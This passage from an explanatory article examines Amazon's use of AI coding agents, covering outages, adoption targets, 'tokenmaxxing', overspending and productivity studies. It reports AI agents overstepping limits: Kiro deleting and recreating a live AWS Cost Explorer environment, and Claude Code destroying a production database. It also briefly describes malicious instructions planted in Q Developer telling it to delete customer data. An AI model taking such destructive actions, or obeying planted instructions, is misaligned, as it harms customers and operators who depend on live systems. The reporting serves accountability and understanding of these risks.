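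Even so, Amazon's engineers may no longer be using Kiro in a few years. In the June discussion on Hacker News, a commenter who claimed to have spent five years at Amazon said that the company likes to run several competing tools for the same job, compare them, and drop the worst after a couple of years. As examples, the commenter recalled Amazon moving from Chime to Slack to Teams for messages, and from WorkDocs to Quip to Confluence for documents. Chime and WorkDocs were Amazon's own products, and their replacements all came from other companies.

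## Has AI-written code caused failures at Amazon?

Nobody has publicly shown that AI-written code has caused failures at Amazon. Amazon has acknowledged three failures that involved AI tools in the months up to March 2026, but blames human error for all of them. Only two have published explanations. In one, Kiro deleted a live system, and in the other, an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice. Faulty code was not the reported problem in either. An internal document described a wider pattern of incidents linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", but Amazon disputes that AI was to blame.

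### The Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Customers' own websites and databases did not depend on it.

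Deleting an environment (the servers, databases and settings that a program runs on) can be a sensible way to fix a fault. If a template describes the whole environment, software can build a fresh copy without the fault. This harms nobody on a test system, but on a live one customers lose the service until the new copy works. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro deleted the environment through CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates and removes resources from templates. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has explained why recovery took 13 hours.

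Employees told the Financial Times that the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally requires for such changes. They also said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that users configure which actions it can take. Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had told Kiro to stop asking.

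The Financial Times published its report on 20 February 2026, and Amazon quickly responded in a blog post. The table lists the claims with Amazon's replies, including its statements to reporters.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | "User error": a misconfigured role gave the engineer too much access |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no other figure |
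| Extent | One system used by customers | One service in one of 39 regions |
| Customers who noticed | No figure | No customer inquiries |
| Second approval | Not required of the engineers involved | Peer review for production access made mandatory afterwards |
| Another outage | An earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that it affected AWS |

Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects to the description "one of 39 regions". He says Cost Explorer failed for AWS's entire mainland China partition, the separate version of AWS that customers there use. The two descriptions could both be accurate if AWS runs Cost Explorer for all of mainland China from one region, since a failure in that region would have left every customer there without it.

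The number of customers affected is unknown. Some may have noticed the problem even though there were no inquiries. Many companies check their cloud spending only every week or month, and a customer who found the page broken might have tried again the next day.

Despite its denial, Amazon accepts that the other outage happened and disputes only which part of the company it hit. It had already told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and after the blog post a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Three employees said Q Developer was involved, but nobody has published what it did or what broke.

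A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". They were much smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT and other services offline. The Financial Times mentioned that outage for comparison but did not connect it with AI.

### The shopping site's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March. During the worst, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see their account details or view prices for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment".

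Treadwell, who had co-signed the Kiro memo in November, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently" and asked them to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" (each fault spread widely) and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note's list of contributing factors included new use of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

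Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions of the note. She also dates the pattern described in the original note back to the third quarter of 2025. The deletion may have been meant to hide an embarrassing finding, or someone may have checked the incidents and decided the first draft was wrong.

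In its second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the week's incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in the incident involving AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that Amazon's systems had let the mistake do more damage than it should have. Amazon did not name the tool or say which incident this was.

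Amazon's rebuttal addresses a narrower claim than the one in the briefing note. It covers one week, whereas the note covered several months. "AI-assisted" is also a broader term than "AI-written", since an engineer who asks a chatbot how to change a setting and then types the change has made an AI-assisted change with no AI-written code. Both documents could therefore be accurate. Amazon has not published a list of the earlier incidents, so outsiders can't check how many involved AI or how much it contributed.

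Amazon also complained that other outlets kept repeating claims after the Financial Times had corrected some of them. One example is *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It blames "inadequate review of AI-generated code" for outages at both the shops and AWS. The entry dates from the day before Amazon's rebuttal, and its summary was AI-generated, so it adds no independent evidence.

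### Did Amazon make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes?

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's briefing note said junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

Both accounts could be true if the note described an existing practice, which Amazon could truthfully say was not new. Treadwell might also have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or meant it only for some teams. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. That could mean extra checks on every change to the checkout page, whether or not the engineer used AI.

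Such a rule would be simpler to enforce than one limited to AI-assisted changes, because a reviewer can easily see that a change affects checkout but may not be able to tell whether its author used AI. If AI-assisted changes needed an extra signature, engineers in a hurry would also have a reason not to mention the AI.

The only new review rule Amazon has confirmed is mandatory peer review for production access, which AWS introduced after the December outage. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not made clear whether this meant access for an agent. If a colleague reviews an engineer's access once and the engineer then lets Kiro work alone for a month, the review protects much less than a check on each change would.

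Amazon was still reluctant to define good practice in October. Terkowitz (2026) told the company's software engineers in a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, that any definition of good AI-powered engineering would probably look "antiquated by this time next year". That is a reasonable worry about detailed rules, but some precautions, such as having a second person check before anyone deletes a live system, are older than coding agents and unlikely to go out of date so quickly.

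### Was the model, the permissions or the review at fault?

Amazon's explanation of the December outage is correct but incomplete. Kiro could not have carried out the deletion if the engineer's role had not allowed it. But Cost Explorer would also have stayed up if the model had chosen a smaller repair, or if a colleague had stopped the plan. All three failures may have been necessary for the outage, so it is wrong to present it as "user error, not AI error". Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the mistake, but pointed out that an agent made this one.

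A record of the Kiro session would help to show how far the model caused the failure. If the engineer asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, the model followed a bad instruction. If the engineer asked for a minor repair and the model had information showing that the system was live, it made a bad decision. Amazon could also give the same request to Kiro 100 times in a copy of the system, and to a group of engineers. If Kiro chose deletion 40 times and the engineers never did, the model would be a large part of the problem. If the engineers often chose it too, the more likely cause would be information given to both, such as documentation that wrongly described the environment as disposable.

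Amazon says the engineer's permissions were "broader than expected" but does not say whether the extra ones allowed the deletion. If the role Amazon intended the engineer to have also allowed it, the misconfiguration made no difference. To test its explanation, Amazon would need to compare that role with the one the engineer had.

Reviewers could examine Kiro's plan without knowing how it turned out. If most approved it, peer review would probably not have prevented the outage. Amazon's internal postmortem may answer some of these questions, but the company has not released it. Amazon seems to have found more than one weakness, since it added peer review and staff training, neither of which it would need just to correct a role. However, Amazon says it makes improvements after incidents whatever their impact.

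In *'We may be flying blind'*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a June AWS paper warning that unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble. The paper doesn't establish what caused the December outage, but it makes Amazon's description of the outage as "not an AI autonomy issue" harder to accept without the session record.

In the March incident, an AI tool relied on an old wiki page that somebody had left in place, an engineer followed the tool's advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI". An engineer reading the page directly could also have been misled, but might have noticed that nobody had edited it for years. If the tool's answer left out the page's age, it removed a useful warning. Amazon could find out by checking whether the answer included a link or a date.

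None of this shows whether AI makes failures more frequent. Amazon said in February that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. A fair comparison would count incidents per thousand changes, with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty and risk. Even if the rates were equal, total incidents could still rise if agents let engineers make more changes. If one change in a thousand causes an incident, going from 10,000 changes a week to 20,000 would raise the number of incidents from 10 a week to 20.

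Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their teams handling more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages. Quinn argues that the cuts also undermine the remedy, peer review, which needs experienced people with time to do it.

Quinn also finds Amazon's reaction revealing, because he can't remember AWS ever publishing a blog post to correct coverage of an ordinary outage, yet Amazon published two about AI in three weeks. The posts are good evidence that Amazon worries about the reputation of its AI tools, but not that its corrections are wrong.

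### What developers told the Guardian

The Guardian published its interviews with Amazon staff on 11 March, the same day as Amazon's second rebuttal. Bansal spoke to more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, all anonymous. They described spending time correcting what AI tools produced, a more ordinary problem than outages.

Dina, the New York developer who said she often had to repair or discard Kiro's code, is the only one of them quoted as naming Kiro. Lisa, a supply chain engineer, said AI tools helped her about one time in three, and that even then checking the results with colleagues could take longer than doing the job without AI. Denny, who works on software for the retail business, had a teammate who said an internal agent had saved about a week of work on a feature. Denny found dozens of comments in the code review from colleagues pointing out basic problems.

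Denny's account is the most useful because it involves a written record as well as an opinion. His teammate counted the time saved writing the code, but not the time colleagues spent reviewing it or the time needed to fix it. The case is also an example of review working, since the comments came from people who had read the code. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), another anonymous Amazon engineer describes the opposite, saying that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Both could be right about their own teams. Will, a user experience researcher, told Bansal that trainers advised staff to review each step carefully, but that some also said staff could ask the AI to check its own work.

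A handful of interviews can show that these problems occur and how they waste time, but not how common they are. If only 5% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees were unhappy with its AI tools, that would be 17,500 people, and a reporter could easily find seven of them. Staff with complaints may also be more willing to talk to a journalist, particularly during layoffs. Dina lost her job a few days after her interview. On the other hand, satisfied employees had little reason to speak anonymously, while critics still at Amazon took some risk.

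An Amazon spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, replied that the "vast majority" of teams said they were getting a lot of value from the AI tools they used. She gave no figure either. Her statement doesn't contradict Dina's or Denny's account, because an employee can find a tool valuable overall and still spend hours each week correcting it.

### Would a wider choice of tools be safer?

The Financial Times linked the first two failures to Kiro and Q Developer, both made by Amazon. By February, when Amazon was defending stricter requirements for outside tools in production code, Kiro, the in-house agent it recommended, had already deleted part of a live service, Cost Explorer. Amazon's engineers knew Kiro's makers and could inspect its design, but this did not prevent the damage that an engineer's excessive permissions allowed.

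Attackers can also compromise tools built in-house. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* describes how a hacker uploaded malicious instructions to Q Developer, Amazon's own coding tool, that told it to delete data from customers' computers.

Outside tools can fail much as Kiro did. Nolan reports that Claude Code destroyed the live version of a website that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using it to update, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish the real parts from duplicates that were safe to delete. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. Grigorev said he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have stopped it. He was not working for Amazon, but an Amazon engineer with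 similar access could make the same mistake.

All three failures that Amazon has acknowledged happened before the May rollout, so they can't be used to compare Kiro with Claude Code or Codex. Later failures will also be hard to attribute. On 17 July, AWS showed some customers estimated bills in the quadrillions of dollars. According to The Stack, AWS traced the error to a configuration change that stopped updates to the data its billing system uses to convert units. An engineer could make such a change by hand or with any of the three agents, and the faulty bills wouldn't show which.

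The May rollout gave Amazon more configurations to check. If a security team finds that Kiro can delete live databases and fixes this only in Kiro's settings, Claude Code and Codex may still be able to delete them. Limiting what the engineer's role can do covers all three tools, as does peer review of every production change, provided reviewers can keep up with the volume. Amazon said a misconfigured role caused the December outage, which is a good reason to fix roles before adding more agents. It has not said whether it did so before May.

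Offering more than one coding agent also has some safety benefits. A malicious update to one agent would not reach engineers who use another, and a second model may find an error that the first one missed. But if an engineer asks Codex to review Claude's code and doesn't read the code themselves, it still hasn't been checked by a human.

Amazon has meanwhile become more willing to release code that no person wrote. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) announced in November that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. This is a fairly safe way to try AI-written code, because a bug in the emulator doesn't take down AWS itself. Agents could also use the emulator to practise a deletion before attempting it on a live system. But if the emulator's code turns out to be faulty, Amazon won't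 be able to say that no AI-written code was involved.

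## How did Amazon push and measure AI use, and what did it cost?

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and gave managers dashboards that showed who was using it, though it said it did not require teams to use AI. Some employees gave AI agents pointless work to raise their scores. In late May 2026, about three weeks after Haughwout's note, Amazon closed the leaderboard that had encouraged this. It has not published what it spends on AI for its own staff. The best-documented losses are about $2.5 million of wasted or unplanned spending across three projects, which senior engineers described to colleagues in July. Most of that went on a failed attempt to match product data using a Claude model, not on engineers writing code with Claude Code.

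### The 80% target

Amazon's target for AI use became widely known on 12 May, the day Codex was due to reach its staff, when the Financial Times reported on how employees were gaming their AI scores. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. The figure had been circulating inside the company since at least March, when an engineer called Jack told Bansal that some managers were trying to get at least 80% of their team using AI tools weekly. He also described a dashboard that showed each team's use of generative AI.

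A weekly target is easy to meet. If seven people in a team of ten already use AI, the manager can reach 80% by persuading one more to open Kiro once. The target can get people to try a tool, but like Amazon's adoption figures for Kiro, it shows very little about how they work.

Amazon's retail division also had an 80% target, but for the share of its engineering teams that adopted "AI-native" practices, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which draws on an internal document obtained by Business Insider. About 60% of the teams had adopted them by February. In a December 2025 re:Invent talk transcribed by DEV Community, Bethany Otto, who works on Amazon's internal developer tools, described AI-native teams as using AI throughout the life of a program, from the first idea to long-term maintenance. This is much harder than using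 AI once a week. The retail division also expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold during 2026.

Amazon tracked AI adoption in several ways. The Information reported that a system called Clarity recorded how often employees used AI tools, as well as their office attendance. The retail division counted monthly users and weekly deployments (releases of software into live use) per engineer. Maria, a former product manager, told Bansal that the questions in the short survey employees see when they log in used to be about her career and team, but were increasingly about whether she used AI every day and considered herself a "power user".

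### Did Amazon make AI compulsory?

"We don't mandate teams use AI tools," Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told Bansal in March. In May, Amazon said in PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* that it has no central mandate, and that it tracks tokens to understand cost and efficiency but does not encourage managers to judge developers by their token use.

Amazon's 80% target is compatible with its denial of a mandate, since the target leaves room for one developer in five to avoid AI. But managers can still insist on AI use without a central mandate. Sarah, a software engineer, said her team's principal engineer had told his staff that he checked the AI dashboard every day. He didn't need an order from head office to do that, and his staff could reasonably conclude that they had better use AI.

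Amazon's account fits less well with the reports about promotions. Lisa, the supply chain engineer who found AI useful about one time in three, said the template for promotion documents now asked how the candidate had used AI. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that managers considered who was "all-in on AI" when deciding promotions. MacLachlan replied that Amazon does not instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. Even if so, a manager who reads how each candidate used AI is likely to give it some weight.

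Employees also had the layoffs in mind. In June 2025 Jassy had told the whole company that AI would reduce its corporate workforce and that staff should "use and experiment with AI whenever you can". By March 2026 Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in four months. Jassy has denied that AI was the reason, but Denny, the retail engineer, said people who failed to adapt feared losing their jobs in the next round. Workers with that fear may see little difference between a strong recommendation and a rule. More than 1,000 workers had signed a petition against what they called an "aggressive rollout".

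### KiroRank and MeshClaw

KiroRank was an internal leaderboard that scored employees on their activity in Kiro. A group of employees built it, and Amazon later described it as a beta dashboard that was never a formal or approved tool. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that heavy users could earn badges, called PhoneTool awards inside the company.

MeshClaw, a separate program also made by a small team at Amazon, lets employees create agents for routine jobs. Its agents can start code deployments, sort email and work in apps such as Slack. One employee told the Financial Times that "some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage". Using AI on needless work to raise one's measured token use is called tokenmaxxing.

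An agent makes this easy because it keeps working after the employee has stopped. The hypothetical forty-round job described earlier sends 1.96 million tokens to the model. An employee who set an agent to repeat such a job ten times overnight, perhaps reorganising an already tidy inbox, would add nearly 20 million tokens to their total by morning. At $3 per million tokens and without caching, that would cost $58.80, though the employee would not see the bill.

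Amazon told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but some doubted it. "Managers are looking at it," one employee told the Financial Times, adding that tracking creates "perverse incentives" and that some colleagues were very competitive. An employee admitted to 404 Media that, after management said they were not using AI enough, they cheated by using it for pointless work because that was the quickest way to satisfy a manager.

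Amazon switched KiroRank off in the last week of May. Fortune (2026) gives the date as 29 May, although Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* says staff learned that week that it was already off. Treadwell told employees that KiroRank's makers had "good intentions" but that it had led to extra cost, and he asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

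Treadwell's explanation is more convincing than Amazon's official one, that the leaderboard had met its goal. If that were the whole reason, a senior vice president would not have had to tell people to stop wasting AI. Amazon's description of the leaderboard as unofficial is only a partial defence. Employees made it, but Amazon had set the adoption target and built the tracking, which gave staff a reason to care about their rank.

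### Why a token count stops measuring work

Suppose two engineers, Priya and Tom, each finish four equally useful features a week. Priya uses 20 million tokens and Tom uses 40 million, because he lets his conversations with the agent run on and the software keeps resending them. As long as nobody ranks them, the difference is useful, because their manager can see that Tom uses twice as many tokens for the same result and show him how to start a fresh session for each job.

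A leaderboard of token use ranks Tom first. Priya, who wants a promotion, sets an agent to summarise her old emails every night, which adds 30 million tokens a week. She now leads with 50 million, but both still finish four features. Before the ranking, her token count changed only when her work or methods did, but now it also changes when she wants a better score. The manager can't tell from the number why it changed. At $3 per million tokens, her summaries cost $90 a week. If 1,000 engineers did the same, Amazon would spend about $4.7 million a year on the summaries.

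This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The problem is especially bad with tokens because using them efficiently lowers the score. An engineer who tells the agent exactly which file to open saves it a search, but scores lower than a colleague who lets it read the whole project.

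Rewarding use still has some merit. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the practice did not sound healthy, but also that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Counting tokens may be good enough to find engineers who have never tried an agent. It becomes less useful once everybody has started, because the difference between 20 million and 50 million tokens could come from a large project or from summarising email.

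### What do normalised deployments measure?

Amazon replaced token totals with a measure called normalised deployments. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, it measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The Decoder's later article, *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, describes it as AI-generated code that is useful. Neither article explains how Amazon decides which code is meaningful or useful.

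An earlier Amazon Science paper, *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices*, uses "normalized deployments per builder week" to mean roughly the number of releases to production per developer per week, after some adjustment. The researchers recorded the share of a team using Amazon Q Developer as a separate variable, so an engineer who wrote every line by hand could score as well as one who used an agent. If Amazon kept this definition in 2026, it has to combine the measure with usage records to learn anything about AI. It may instead have changed the definition to count only releases that involved AI.

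The word "normalised" is also unclear. Teams release software in different ways, so a raw count would be unfair. In AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience*, from July 2025, Haughwout explains that Amazon counts deployments for microservices, small programs that a team can release by itself. For mobile apps, which go out on a schedule, it counts completed pull requests. Amazon presumably adjusts these counts to make them comparable, but it has not published the formula.

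The new measure would stop Priya's trick on either definition, because email summaries never reach production. Releases are also closer than tokens to what customers receive. Haughwout had warned in the same post, ten months before KiroRank closed, that measures tied too closely to specific activities risk "being gamed".

Deployment counts can still mislead. Amazon Science found that teams whose engineers received more urgent alerts appeared more efficient, because an alert often leads to a repair and the repair is itself a deployment. A team with an unreliable service could score well by fixing it over and over. A team could also double its count by splitting each change into two.

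Otto said in her talk that Amazon guards against such problems with "tension metrics", which track quality alongside speed. One is the number of serious faults that needed human attention per normalised deployment. This should expose a team that releases quickly and breaks things, but a team could also lower its rate by splitting its changes into smaller releases, unless Amazon's normalisation accounts for release size. For example, a team with 10 serious faults in 100 deployments has a rate of 0.10. If it split every change in two, it would have 10 faults in 200 deployments, a rate of 0.05, and would look twice as fast and twice as safe without having improved.

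Otto also argued that comparing each team with its own past, instead of with other teams, makes the system resistant to Goodhart's law. This removes the contest that made KiroRank attractive, but a team that started splitting its changes into smaller ones would still appear to have improved greatly over the year.

### The overspending cases of July 2026

In the last week of July, senior engineers told an internal meeting that moving work from conventional software to AI models had caused "catastrophically expensive" mistakes, while similar mistakes in conventional software had been "trivially cheap". On 30 July, the Financial Times reported three cases from the meeting.

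| Project | Reported sum | What the sum covers | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching authors to product listings | $1.8 million | Probably all the spending | Five months |
| Financial auditing tool | About $541,000 | Unplanned spending | Not reported |
| Faster deliveries | $134,000 | Unplanned spending | More than two weeks |

The largest project used Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with products on Amazon's site. A program sent the model records, and the model returned possible matches. The project ran 860% over budget and then failed. TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude* misleadingly refers to "menial coding tasks", and Morales (2026) uses nearly the same phrase in *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task*. Engineers presumably wrote the program, with or without an agent,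 but the reported spending was on the matching, so the case shows little about what Claude Code costs Amazon.

Most accounts treat the $1.8 million as the total. TechSpot and *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* (PYMNTS) both say Amazon "spent" it on the project, and TechRadar says the project ultimately cost that much. A project that is 860% over budget has cost 9.6 times its budget, so a $1.8 million total implies a budget of $187,500. If the $1.8 million was only the excess, the budget was about $209,000 and the total about $2 million, so the budget was close to $200,000 either way.

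At $3 per million input tokens, the price Anthropic listed for Sonnet when it launched Claude Code, $1.8 million buys 600 billion input tokens, enough for about 306,000 of the forty-round coding jobs described earlier. The real total was probably lower because the model's answers cost five times as much per token, though Amazon may not pay list price.

A small mistake can produce a bill like this. If each comparison of an author with a product used 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, it would cost three quarters of a cent. The budget of $187,500 would pay for 25 million comparisons, and $1.8 million would pay for 240 million. An engineer could cause the difference by scheduling the job to run roughly ten times as often as planned, or by letting it recheck records that had not changed. An ordinary program comparing names would make the same extra comparisons for so little money that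 nobody would need to notice. Amazon has not said what went wrong.

The five months it took to detect the problem are more worrying than the sum. If the job spent money at an even rate, it cost about $12,000 a day and used up its budget in 16 days, so someone who caught it after two weeks would have found a failing project that was still within budget. Faster detection was possible, since the delivery project's team found its problem in a little over two weeks, with an unplanned cost of $134,000.

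Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* that AWS sells the cost controls Amazon needed, including caching, cheaper models and discounts for batched work. These would have reduced the bill, but most of them don't reveal a mistake. If batch pricing had halved the cost, the project would still have spent $900,000, 380% over budget. An alert when spending reached the $187,500 budget would have helped more. According to TechSpot, Amazon's engineers are now working on automatic limits and on tracking spending as it happens.

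Amazon told PYMNTS that critics were "cherry-picking small, isolated examples" from teams that were learning from one another. The examples are small for a company with more than $180 billion in revenue each quarter. They also came from a meeting meant to teach people about mistakes, so they were probably among the worst. But they may not be isolated. The engineers told staff that the overspending was not a one-off, and a senior employee said it was "difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs". If Amazon took five months to notice its largest known case, it may have missed others.

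### What does an engineer's agent cost per day?

Amazon doesn't publish the cost of coding agents for its own engineers, but we can roughly estimate it by assuming that an engineer gives an agent ten jobs a day, each like the hypothetical one described earlier, and that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added in each round. We also assume the same list price for input, and $15 per million tokens for output.

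Caching greatly reduces the cost of a twenty-round job, because only 48,000 of the 580,000 input tokens are new. The table assumes that repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price when the cache works, and excludes any charge for storing them.

| Ten jobs a day | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty rounds each | $18.90 | $4.54 |
| Forty rounds each | $61.80 | $11.26 |

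With caching, an ordinary day of agent use costs between the price of a coffee and the price of lunch. That cost rises in proportion to the model's price and the number of jobs. An engineer running 50 agents, as one on the Kiro team might, would spend about $563 a day with caching and about $3,090 without it if each agent did ten forty-round jobs.

These are list prices for a mid-priced model. Amazon's real cost depends on its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI and on the cost of running the models in its own data centres. The estimate is still useful for comparing ordinary use with the July mistakes. If 50,000 engineers each spent $11.26 a day, Amazon would spend $1.8 million in just over three days. Small savings across the workforce could therefore matter more than preventing another failed matching job. Amazon seems to be looking for savings. 404 Media obtained leaked messages and dashboards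 about rising AI costs from half a dozen companies, including Amazon.

### The October 2026 guideline

Terkowitz's memo, which Amazon published on 27 October, introduced a new version of the role guideline, which sets out what the company expects of its software engineers. Senior engineers had debated whether to mention AI, since earlier versions had avoided naming particular technologies. They decided to judge engineers by their impact on customers, the business and their teams. That left the question of how managers should use the numbers they had been collecting.

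In the memo, Terkowitz and his colleagues wrote that everybody knows "how deeply flawed these metrics are", including token use, adoption of AI tools, and counts of code changes and reviews. They warned that such numbers do harm as targets, because tokenmaxxing raises costs and counting lines of code encourages engineers to write complicated programs. But they also wrote that the input metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and they expected this to continue for some time.

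*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes a memo in which Amazon concluded that engineers could reasonably use the metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. This goes further than Amazon's statement in May that it tracked tokens to understand cost and efficiency. Amazon did not say in the memo whether the numbers count in formal reviews or promotions, but an engineer who reads that token use is relevant to their career will probably assume that they do.

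The advice to managers is more sensible. They should look at the teams in the lowest tenth for AI adoption to learn why AI isn't working for them, and at the highest tenth to check that heavy use is producing more finished work. The second check would have caught Priya, whose token use rose by 150% while her output stayed the same. The memo also says that finding AI unhelpful for a job should not count as a failing, and that engineers should write down the reasons and discuss them with their manager. This gives people like Lisa an honest alternative to tokenmaxxing, but it also gives them paperwork that a colleague can avoid by running a pointless agent.

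### Why the correlation may not be causal

Amazon's leaders said the metrics were "disconnected from what matters" but also that they correlated well with results. Both statements can be true if some other factor raises token use and results together. In that case, getting a team to use more tokens would raise its costs without improving its results.

The type of work is one possible reason. Suppose Amazon has 100 teams building new products, each using 500 million tokens and making ten releases a week. Another 100 teams maintain old systems, each using 100 million tokens and making four releases a week. Suppose also that AI has no effect on the number of releases in either group. New products need more code, and teams can release it without working around decades of old software. A chart of all 200 teams would still show the heavy users making two and a half times as many releases. If a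 manager pushed the maintenance teams up to 500 million tokens, they would still make four releases a week, and Amazon would pay an extra $120,000 a week at $3 per million tokens.

Differences between engineers could have the same effect. Engineers who are good at their jobs and curious about tools may adopt AI early and also produce more, as they already did before AI existed. Higher output could also raise AI use, because a team with a lot to release gives its agents more jobs and so uses more tokens.

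The memo's explanation for the correlation is that "frontier teams", which have adopted AI most fully, deliver more, while people who are "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics" are falling behind. This is partly circular, because a team whose output isn't growing will fall behind teams whose output is, whatever tools they use. Amazon did not publish the data, the strength of the correlation or its definition of the outputs that matter.

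In the Amazon Science study, Amazon's researchers looked for a causal effect by following teams over nine months as the share of members using Q Developer changed. This let them compare each team with itself and remove fixed differences between teams. They reported early evidence that the tool sped up code reviews and deployments. But Q Developer is an older assistant, and the result doesn't show that using more tokens helps a team that already has an agent.

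AWS's *Measuring the Impact of AI Assistants on Software Development* recommends a simpler test to customers, which is to give an AI assistant to one of two similar teams and compare them over two or three release cycles. With only two teams, a single resignation could decide the result, so a company of Amazon's size would want to assign hundreds of teams at random. In May 2026, Haughwout gave Claude Code to everyone at once. If he had given it to half of the teams first and to the rest two months later, Amazon could have measured what the tool added to Kiro.

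## Do coding agents make engineers in large companies more productive?

Coding agents probably do make engineers in large companies more productive, if productivity means finished changes to code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code or a similar agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. A smaller software company saw larger gains that built up over months. Neither company chose at random who would use the agents, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The gain in software that reaches customers looks smaller, because people still have to review and release what agents write. Amazon has publicised some very fast projects but no comparable figure for its engineers as a whole.

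Researchers also disagree about how to measure productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, though a single study typically used only five. Some researchers time tasks, some count pull requests and others ask developers how productive they feel. More pull requests, like more deployments at Amazon, need not mean more useful work.

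### Randomised trials

The largest randomised trial inside companies tested GitHub Copilot's autocomplete with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, some of whom had to wait for access. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks than those still waiting, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

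The results for single companies were less clear. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues classify an early write-up of the experiment as finding no significant change. Output varies so much between developers that a moderate effect is hard to measure, even with thousands of them.

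The best-known trial of more capable tools found, by contrast, that tasks took 19% longer with AI. From February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which engineers estimate their own gains. But Claude Code was new at the time, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

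METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
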